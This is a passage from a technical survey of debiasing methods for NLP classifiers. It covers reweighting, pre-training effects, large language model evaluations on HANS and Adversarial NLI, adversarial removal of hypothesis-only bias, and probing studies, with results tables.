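where $b$ and $p$ are the first and second models' probabilities for the correct label. If $p$ is 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when $b$ is 0.9 and 0.77 when $b$ is 0.1.

| Training | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0% | 68.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
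| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about half of the gap between standard training and group DRO on MNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments at equal rates does about as well on CivilComments, which makes that result less impressive. The error set may help partly because it contains more of the rarer label. On Waterbirds, the error set over-represented pictures of waterbirds on water, apparently because waterbirds are rare in the data, even though these pictures fit the artefact. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points.

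It seems important to choose the error set early and keep it fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated it during the second round of training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes through the data but 77.1% with updates every 10. This supports the idea that early mistakes carry information that later ones don't. It may also help explain why CVaR DRO and focal loss do poorly, since both keep reweighting examples according to their current loss.

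The method still needs someone to know the artefact, because $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings have to be tuned for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they were tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Standard training with well-chosen settings scored 72.6% and 47.2%. However, the labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 examples worked as well as a set ten times larger.

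### Predicting whether the model is right

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, apply the idea to social bias, meaning here that a classifier treats people differently by race or gender. They add a "success detector", a small classifier that reads the main model's internal representation of a text and predicts whether the main model will classify it correctly. The detector never learns what the task is. If it can nevertheless predict the outcome, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the main model is probably using a simple feature. Each example then has the weight

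$$w_i = (1-s_i)^{\gamma}$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, success or failure. Predictable mistakes therefore lose weight as well as predictable successes. The two models train together, but the detector's own loss does not affect the main model's representations.

They tested BERT on classifying the sentiment of tweets, with African American or mainstream US English as a stand-in for the writer's race, and on identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The gap in the table is a typical difference between two groups in how often the model recognises a true label, so 0 is ideal. The comparison method in the last row replaces the success detector with one that predicts race or gender, so it needs those labels in training.

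| Training | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, race gap | Occupation, accuracy | Occupation, gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 0.194 | 84.6% | 0.136 |
| Race or gender detector | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 |

BLIND reduced the race gap by a tenth, less than Just Train Twice did, and left the gender gap unchanged. But it lowered the correlation between the gender gap in each occupation and the share of women in it from 0.81 to 0.69. A detector trained on random labels had no significant effect, so the gains do not come merely from disturbing the weights.

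BLIND has a practical advantage over Just Train Twice because its settings can be chosen without race or gender labels, which Just Train Twice used. Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest debiasing settings that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy. However, this rule can lower accuracy without any evidence that the social bias has fallen.

### Easy examples that involve no artefact

If the premise says that a man is playing a guitar and the hypothesis says that a man is playing an instrument, a small model may label the pair correctly because it has learned that a guitar is an instrument, rather than by relying on an artefact. A method that discounts examples the small model gets right easily will also discount this one when training the main model.

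BLIND mostly reduced the weight of examples that BERT had already learned, much as plain focal loss does. Its detector predicts whether BERT will get an example right, and BLIND penalises the example when the detector gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. This happened for 94% of the examples that BERT got right on the sentiment task and 95% on the occupation task, but for only 22% and 33% of those it got wrong.

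The shallow model in self-debiasing also learns more than artefacts. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models and tested them on MNLI. The models got 56% to 59% of the pairs right where a simple word-overlap model was wrong, and 48% to 50% where a hypothesis-only model was wrong. They did much better on the pairs that those two simple models got right (79% to 85% and 72% to 77%, respectively), so they relied on both artefacts. Some of their success on the harder pairs may come from using one artefact where the other fails, but part of it probably comes from learning how the two sentences in a pair relate.

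Sanh and colleagues pushed this further with a larger weak learner of 41 million parameters. BERT then got 97% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right, but only 3% of the entailment pairs and 28% of MNLI, which is below chance. The weak learner had solved so much of the task that BERT learned mainly from the examples it got wrong. Judged only on HANS's non-entailment pairs, this BERT would have looked like the best model.

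Smaller weak learners can do similar damage. With TinyBERT as the weak learner and SNLI as training data, the product lowered BERT's accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard part of SNLI and from 55.3% to 49.3% on NLI Diagnostics, although it helped on some other datasets. On SQuAD, it reduced F1 from 88.7 to 83.1, and on passages with misleading sentences it raised F1 by only one point, to 54.9. Adding cross-entropy raised these scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned more useful information from SQuAD than from MNLI, so removing all of it did harm.

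### Wrong labels among the errors

Like other methods that favour hard examples, Just Train Twice gives more weight to mislabelled examples. One claim in FEVER is that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968. The evidence describes it as a single from 1998, but the annotated label is "supported". If the first model correctly answers "refuted", this example goes into the error set.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to keep such examples out of the error set. They measured how far each example's internal representation was from the centre of its labelled class, adjusting for how spread out the class was. Misclassified examples unusually far from the centre kept their normal weight. Of 100 outliers sampled from FEVER, 24 had annotation errors, compared with 1 of 100 other sampled examples. For MNLI, the numbers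 were 10 and 4.

The change raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 75.5% to 77.3%, compared with 72.0% for standard training. On FEVER, worst-group accuracy barely changed (50.5% before and 50.2% after), but average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. Wrong labels may be only part of the explanation. Nine in ten of the sampled MNLI outliers had acceptable labels. Most of the outliers in the error set also came from the entailment class, while the group that improved consisted of neutral pairs with negation.

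### Artefacts that a model does not learn first

The opposite failure occurs when an artefact is too subtle or too unreliable for the first model to pick up, so the examples that contradict it do not stand out. Fazla and Hashemi give a condition for early losses to separate these examples from those that fit the artefact. Under this condition, an artefact that fits only 60% of examples has to be five times as strong as the relevant feature. This agrees with Utama and colleagues' finding that BERT relied less on the numbers early in training when the numbers were less reliable.

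Negation in MNLI is a natural example. In Just Train Twice, the worst group on this dataset is neutral pairs with a negation word, which made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. The error set contained 67% of this group, which implies that roughly 30% of all training examples were in the error set. Entailed pairs with a negation word also contradict the artefact, but they were only 1.14 times as common in the error set as in the full data. Nearly all the extra weight therefore went to pairs that were difficult for other reasons. The clearest effect was on contradictions with a negation word, which fit the artefact and were only a fifth as common in the error set as in the full data. This may explain why the method gained less on MNLI than on CivilComments, where the worst group's share rose from 0.9% to 7.8%.

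Several artefacts in the same data make the problem harder, since an example can fit one and contradict another. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests debiasing methods on such data without giving them any information about the artefacts. The main test uses the UrbanCars image dataset and a simple classifier on frozen features from CLIP, a large pre-trained model. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than the same classifier without debiasing. Results may differ for text, but this is a reason to compare any such method with standard training on the same features.

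Another approach is to find the unknown artefact first and then treat it as known. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Earlier work clustered a model's internal representations, which yields numbered groups of examples that are hard to interpret. *UNMASK* instead produces readable logical expressions, which for NLI might pick out hypotheses that contain "nobody" or "never". A researcher can check whether such a rule describes an artefact or a real part of the task, and then use it to label groups for group DRO or to write counterfactual examples. A researcher cannot make this check from a shallow model's probability, because it is equally high for an artefact and for an easy inference.

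## Relying on pre-training and rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that a well pre-trained model can learn from the few counterexamples in an ordinary dataset if it trains for long enough. If they are right, a practitioner can get much of the intended benefit of debiasing by choosing a better model. This requires no knowledge of the artefact and no special loss, and it usually also raises accuracy on ordinary test data.

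### Better models on the same data

The researchers fine-tuned five models on MNLI and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) with standard training. One had BERT's architecture but started from random parameters, with no pre-training. BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million) were pre-trained on 16 GB of text. The two RoBERTa models have the same architectures but were pre-trained on about 160 GB. Each model trained for 20 passes over the training data, and the researchers kept the version that did best on ordinary validation data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

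| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, the model without pre-training did no better than chance, while RoBERTa-large got more than three quarters of the pairs right. Even RoBERTa-base did better than BERT-base did with any of the debiasing losses or selection methods described above, the best of which reached 70.5%. Most of those methods also lowered accuracy on MNLI, whereas the better models raised it. But on PAWS, pre-training made little difference, and every model did worse than one that never predicts "paraphrase".

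The amount of text may not be the only reason for RoBERTa's lead over BERT. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) explains that RoBERTa also drops one of BERT's two pre-training tasks and varies which words the model has to guess. The survey cites evidence that compressed models are much less robust than the originals, which supports the view that model size matters for robustness.

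HANS may understate how well these models handle word overlap. In a comparison by He, RoBERTa-large classified 99.9% of HANS's entailment pairs correctly but only 56.2% of its non-entailment pairs. On high-overlap pairs from MNLI, it scored 97.1% and 93.6% respectively. BERT-base's gap between the two labels was 86 points on HANS and 14 on the MNLI pairs. HANS's templates use constructions that may be rare in the fine-tuning data, so a model can fail on them without simply following the overlap rule. However, the MNLI pairs may overstate the models' ability, since models could use other artefacts, such as "not" in a contradiction, to predict the label.

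### Deleting the counterexamples

Pre-training could let a model handle patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, or it could help the model learn from the few relevant examples in that data. Tu and colleagues deleted those examples to find out which explanation was right.

They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, fewer than two in a thousand. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, so their criteria must have differed.) They then deleted increasing numbers of non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and accuracy on HANS fell. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance, like the models without pre-training. Deleting the same number of pairs at random caused no such fall. RoBERTa-large seemed slightly more resistant than the others.

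Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models generalise from minority examples but do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. However, the deleted 6.4% comes to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably help too. The deletion also makes the artefact more reliable, because nearly all of the remaining high-overlap pairs are entailments. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of losing counterexamples from the effect of a more reliable artefact.

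Results for the three HANS heuristics also support the conclusion, since BERT-base did best on the heuristic with the most counterexamples in MNLI. About 85% of the 727 pairs break only the general lexical overlap rule, which leaves roughly 110 that resemble HANS's subsequence or constituent examples. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

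A plausible explanation is that a pre-trained model already represents who did what to whom, and needs only a few hundred examples to learn that this matters for the label. A model with random parameters would have to learn the syntax from those same examples. Last-layer retraining improves worst-group accuracy without changing a network's internal features, which also suggests that useful features are often present but underused. Tu and colleagues leave open why large models do not just memorise the few minority examples.

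### Why PAWS is harder

QQP also has 247 counterexamples, which are non-paraphrases whose two questions contain exactly the same words. To see why these helped so little, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. Every model soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and 90% was hard to reach even with all the examples.

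HANS pairs come from a handful of templates, and their sentences average 9.2 words. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex syntax. One non-paraphrase pairs a question about what is classy if you're poor but trashy if you're rich with the same question after "poor" and "rich" are swapped. BERT and RoBERTa were less accurate on the longer and more complex pairs. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on the artefact, and a few hundred may be enough for one but far too few for another.

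### Longer training

In McCoy and colleagues' original experiment, BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% with the same kind of model, which they attribute mainly to longer training. Accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth training pass, well after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. The extra passes raised the validation loss without reducing ordinary accuracy. Tu and colleagues suggest the model may have become less confident while still choosing the right labels. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest therefore keeps an early version that still follows the overlap rule, which may explain why BERT did better on HANS without early stopping in Rajič and colleagues' experiments.

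Some of the gains credited to debiasing may therefore reflect a baseline that was trained too briefly. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS with standard training and 63.8% with a product of experts. The second figure is barely higher than what Tu and colleagues got from longer standard training, although the two setups differ and BERT's HANS score in their experiments had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. Longer training cannot explain all of the gains, however, because Clark and colleagues started from a baseline of 62.4% and still gained almost seven points by reweighting.

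### Learning related tasks together

When counterexamples are very rare, Tu and colleagues recommend multi-task learning, in which a model trains on several datasets at once. The datasets share one pre-trained network, but each has its own final layer. For HANS, they trained on MNLI together with SNLI, QQP and PAWS. For PAWS, they trained on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Model and training | HANS | PAWS, Quora part | PAWS, Wikipedia part |
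|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one dataset | 62.5% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| BERT-base, several | 68.2% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-base, one dataset | 74.1% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa-base, several | 72.8% | 51.7% | 57.7% |

Accuracy on MNLI fell by at most one point, and accuracy on QQP rose slightly. BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from the lexical overlap examples, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. RoBERTa did not improve on HANS, perhaps because it had already learned what it could from MNLI's counterexamples.

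Further deletions suggest that the extra datasets help the model learn from counterexamples in the main dataset. When Tu and colleagues deleted 228 QQP pairs that used the same words but weren't paraphrases, BERT's accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after random deletions. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, which was only an extra dataset here, had about the same effect as deleting random MNLI pairs. Leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by just 0.6 points.

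On the Quora part of PAWS, even the best score is far below what a model would get by never answering "paraphrase", so the gains may mean only that the models gave that answer less often.

### What this implies for debiasing

Nearly all the methods in the previous sections raise the influence of minority examples. Templates and human adversaries supply more of these examples, selection and reweighting increase their share, and a product of experts shrinks the training signal from the other examples. If Tu and colleagues are right, the methods are more alike than their designs suggest, and each should work best where the data already has counterexamples or the method adds them.

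The detailed results in *UNMASK* agree with this. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap, from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituents and from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences. The three categories rank in the same order as in Tu and colleagues' results for standard training. Changing the loss made the model learn more from the counterexamples, but the gains were smallest where MNLI has few of them.

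Debiasing also helps better models less. For example, Wu and colleagues' filtered data helped RoBERTa-large much less than it helped BERT. But neither a better model nor reweighting can make up for a complete lack of counterexamples in the training data.

### Large language models without fine-tuning

A large language model can do NLI from instructions alone, so it does not have to learn the artefacts of a particular training set. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without fine-tuning or examples, while fine-tuned BERT scored 52% and 84%.

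Results for the older GPT-4 show where the remaining errors on HANS are. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the model on each heuristic, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy on non-entailment pairs.

| GPT-4 | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
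| Step-by-step reasoning | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |

GPT-4 also got at least 94% of the entailment pairs right, so it was not just answering "not entailed" more often. Reasoning helped with one heuristic and hurt with another.

Size alone did not guarantee such results. With three examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got fewer than 4% of the non-entailment pairs right, far fewer than the 7-billion-parameter version. The examples can also mislead a model. He describes experiments in which GPT-3 followed artefacts that researchers had planted in the prompt's examples. It followed them less when there were more examples or when the artefacts were less reliable, so counterexamples seem to matter in prompts as well.

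In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested two models throughout pre-training on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with four examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model overtook fine-tuned BERT on Adversarial NLI after about 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS. The researchers found almost no sign that either model scored higher because test examples had appeared in its pre-training data.

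Models now do far better on Adversarial NLI than RoBERTa did in 2019, when it scored 31.1% after training on SNLI and MNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large models without fine-tuning in November 2026.

| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
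| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

Six of the eight models did better on Adversarial NLI than a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on the dataset's training data (56.1%). They had an advantage because workers wrote the examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

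The third round remains the hardest for many models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Without examples in their prompts, the larger versions of Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 scored between 60 and 62. The best result was 66.8, from Gemma 3 with 24 examples.

Small differences between such scores mean little. GPT-4o's accuracy on MNLI was almost ten points lower in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test than in Min and colleagues', probably in part because the prompts differed. Some labels are also debatable. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs on which the largest Llama 3.1 model's answer didn't match the label, and found some ambiguity in every one.

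### What scale leaves in place

High accuracy does not show that a model has stopped using artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for this by deleting all the nouns from each pair. "The dog is not in the park" becomes "The is not in the", which says almost nothing but keeps the negation. They measured how much of its advantage over chance a model retained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

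Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores on original and altered text, and $c$ is the score expected by chance. A model that falls from 90% to 60% on a task with three labels retains 47% of its above-chance score.

A new set of 368 pairs, mostly built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, was meant to rule out memorised test examples. Language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid its best-known artefacts, and volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs but only 37% to 57% on the pairs written to avoid artefacts. When only nouns and verbs were left, so that words such as "not" were gone, all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the pairs written to avoid artefacts.

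All eight models can therefore exploit MNLI's artefacts, but their accuracy does not seem to depend on them. On intact pairs without the artefacts, they scored between 93% and 98%, only one to five points lower than on the MNLI-style pairs. An input such as "The is not in the" contains little information besides the cue, so a model's use of the cue there does not prove that it relies on the cue when the sentence is complete. Pairs in which the artefact points to the wrong label would test this more directly.

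For the negation stress test, Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Adding several phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered it to 67.4%, so the odd wording may account for much of the drop. Including worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt raised accuracy on the negation test to 67.3%.

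More parameters did not make the models less sensitive to these cues. The two OLMo 3 models learned from the same data, and the larger one was ten points more accurate on Adversarial NLI, but on MNLI without nouns they retained almost the same share of their advantage (68% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger). Reasoning did not remove the pattern either, as Grok 4.7 also retained more of its advantage on the new MNLI-style pairs than on those without artefacts.

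Pre-training can also create shortcuts. Most text describes plausible events, so a model can often guess who did what without working out the syntax. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested this with plausible sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" and implausible ones such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." It made the sentences harder by nesting up to six clauses inside one another.

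Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly at the easiest level and between 24% and 52% at the hardest. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses, but with six, the models averaged more than nine points higher on the plausible sentences. Reasoning versions of the models were more accurate, though in their written reasoning they sometimes chose the plausible reading over the one the syntax required.

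Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, because the implausible sentences use unusual verbs such as "echolocated". Sentences with six nested clauses are also extremely rare outside experiments. But no annotator put this pattern into a fine-tuning dataset, so removing artefacts from such datasets would not get rid of it.

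## Whether the artefact is removed from the model or only used less

A model can detect that a hypothesis contains "nobody" without predicting that it contradicts the premise. Debiasing can therefore have two aims. The stricter aim is to remove the artefact, so that no classifier could recover it from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes for each example. The weaker aim is to stop the model's predictions from depending on the artefact. Most of the methods described so far are designed for the weaker aim, because they change the data or the loss on the predictions and don't constrain the representation directly.

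### Training an encoder against a classifier

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, attempted removal for NLI. They started from an unusual objective, predicting the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. "Nobody" gives away the label, but here the model already has the label and must still work out which premise goes with it. By Bayes' rule,

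$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

They treat the last term as a constant, which is a rough approximation because crowdworkers wrote each SNLI hypothesis for its premise. The other two terms reward a model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalise it for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone.

Their first method trains the encoder adversarially, against an added classifier that sees only its representation of the hypothesis. Let $p$ be the probability that the NLI model gives the correct label, and $q$ the probability that the added classifier gives it. Training adjusts the NLI model to maximise the first of these quantities and the added classifier to maximise the second:

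$$\log p - \alpha \log q, \qquad \beta \log q$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the debiasing. The calculation that improves the added classifier also gives the change to the encoder that would help this classifier most. Gradient reversal flips the sign of that change, so the encoder moves in the direction that hurts the classifier.

The second method gives a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples a random premise but keeps their labels. With $s$ for the probability that the model gives the original label after such a swap, training adjusts the model to maximise

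$$(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log s$$

A random premise gives no information about the label, so a model that still predicts the label must be using the hypothesis. Gradient reversal again discourages the encoder from representing the clue in the hypothesis that makes this possible. However, a neutral pair often stays neutral when its premise changes, and the method then penalises a correct answer.

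Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets, some of which appear below. The SPR dataset covers the roles that people and things play in events.

| Test set | Standard | Added classifier | Added classifier, stronger settings | Random premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard part | 68.0% | 66.3% | 63.8% | 55.6% |
| MNLI, matched | 45.9% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
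| NLI Diagnostics | 38.5% | 40.5% | 41.6% | 43.2% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 59.0% | 58.7% | 65.4% |
| SICK | 25.6% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 56.8% |
| Add-One-RTE | 66.2% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 83.5% |

The added classifier improved results on nine of the twelve sets, but by two points or less on eight of them. It lowered accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set by about one point on average. The random premises improved results on only five sets, though by larger amounts, and lowered SNLI accuracy by 11 points on average.

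Some of the large gains are doubtful. The random-premise model that did best on Add-One-RTE scored only 34.6% on SNLI, the dataset it was trained on, which is about the same as always guessing the most common label. Its 17-point gain on Add-One-RTE may therefore come from favouring a common answer in that dataset. Belinkov and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each target dataset, using labelled examples from it.

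The results on the hard part of SNLI are the most difficult to reconcile with the claim that training removed the artefacts. If the encoder had lost only the artefacts, accuracy there should have risen, as it did when other researchers trained InferSent with a product of experts. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the hard part may still contain artefacts. The encoder may also have lost useful information about the hypothesis.

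### Recovering the artefact with a new classifier

The added classifier does badly by the end of training, but that does not prove that the information has gone. In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The encoder had learned to make the original classifier fail, but its output still contained most of the clues.

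The word embeddings may be part of the reason, since training did not change them. Even with a random encoder, a classifier predicted 63.3% of the labels correctly from the hypothesis, far above chance. Strong versions of the random-premise method lowered the new classifier's accuracy below that level, but NLI accuracy also fell.

Several adversarial classifiers should be harder to fool than one. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) tests this on SNLI. Its model scored 79.4% on the whole test set and 69.9% on the hard subset, so a gap of 9.5 points remained.

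Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, took the original objective literally. They trained BART, a pre-trained model that generates text, to write the premise given the hypothesis and a label. To classify a pair, they compute how probable its premise is under each label and choose the label with the highest probability:

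$$p(y \mid P,H) = \frac{p(P \mid y,H)\,p(y \mid H)}{\sum_{y'} p(P \mid y',H)\,p(y' \mid H)}$$

They set $p(y \mid H)$ to one third for every label. Whatever the hypothesis contains, the model's predictions then favour no label when averaged over the premises that are likely under the model. This achieves the weaker aim exactly, at least for those premises, and does not restrict the representation.

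The generative model scored 70.8% on SNLI and 73.2% on the hard part, so the usual gap had disappeared, but it was much less accurate than BART trained as an ordinary classifier, which scored 90.8% and 81.0%. The classifier was better even on the examples where the hypothesis misleads. Writing a premise means predicting many words that have nothing to do with the label, which makes the task much harder to learn.

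### Probing debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what the debiasing losses do to a representation. They trained BERT with debiased focal loss, the product of experts and confidence regularisation, using several kinds of bias-only model and weak learner. They then froze each BERT model, discarded its final layer and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the representation. The probe had to answer one of three questions about a pair:

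- Does the premise contain every word of the hypothesis?
- Is the hypothesis a subsequence of the premise?
- Does the hypothesis contain a negative word, such as "not", "nobody" or "never"?

Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the answer "yes". Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe can memorise its training data. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the representations. The sender trains a probe on the first few answers, uses it to encode the next batch, and retrains it as more answers arrive. A probe that learns slowly wastes bits along the way. The compression is

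$$C = \frac{\text{bits needed without the representations}}{\text{bits needed with them}}$$

Without the representations, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit. A compression of 4 means an answer takes a quarter of a bit on average. The table gives results for word overlap in models trained on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs for the lexical overlap heuristic.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
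|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap model | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap model | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow model | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still. Raising the exponent in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also made overlap easier to extract. After debiasing, nine other linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb, were hardly easier to extract than after standard fine-tuning, so a general improvement in the representation cannot explain the result.

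More robust models tended to have higher compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and artefact, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MNLI (−0.26), where some methods raised compression without improving accuracy on the hard part. For word overlap on SNLI, two methods that used a shallow model also went against the trend, improving HANS accuracy while lowering compression. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models.

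The training objective may explain this, because these losses penalise wrong predictions but not representations that record the artefact. They also emphasise pairs where high overlap misleads. To get these right without getting the others wrong, the model has to detect that overlap is high and then check the syntax. In a product of experts, the main model can also benefit from correcting the bias-only model's mistakes, as happened with Clark and colleagues' artificial data.

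### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the representation, but not that the model uses it. Last-layer retraining is the clearest example, because it can raise worst-group accuracy by many points while leaving the representation, and therefore the probe's result, unchanged. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a more complex classifier might recover it.

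In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) tested separately whether image models encode an artefact and whether they use it. On Waterbirds, a linear probe could identify the background within each type of bird 85.0% of the time after standard training, and 84.6% of the time on average after various debiasing methods. Those methods raised worst-group accuracy from 11.8% to as high as 81.3%. Lu and Ji then amplified the background information in each representation and passed the result to the model's original final layer. If worst-group accuracy falls, that layer still responds to the background.

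Group DRO and last-layer retraining often did better on this test than four methods trained to suppress the background in the representation. Those four frequently made many more background-driven errors when the trace of the background was stronger. They had not erased the background or reliably kept it from affecting the predictions.

### Features that the task needs

Some artefacts should not be removed even if a method could remove them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give an example labelled contradiction, with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the hypothesis becomes "The differential will grow", which no longer contradicts the premise. If an encoder erased negation completely, the rest of the model would receive the same input for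 both hypotheses and give them the same label, so at least one label would be wrong.

By contrast, a model loses nothing by ignoring the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant".

Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $Y(x)$ be the label an example would have if it contained the feature $x$, and $Y(\neg x)$ the label if something else that fits the context took its place. Averaged over contexts, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

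$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(\neg x) \neq y \mid x \text{ present},\, Y = y\big), \qquad \text{PS} = P\big(Y(x) = y \mid x \text{ absent},\, Y \neq y\big)$$

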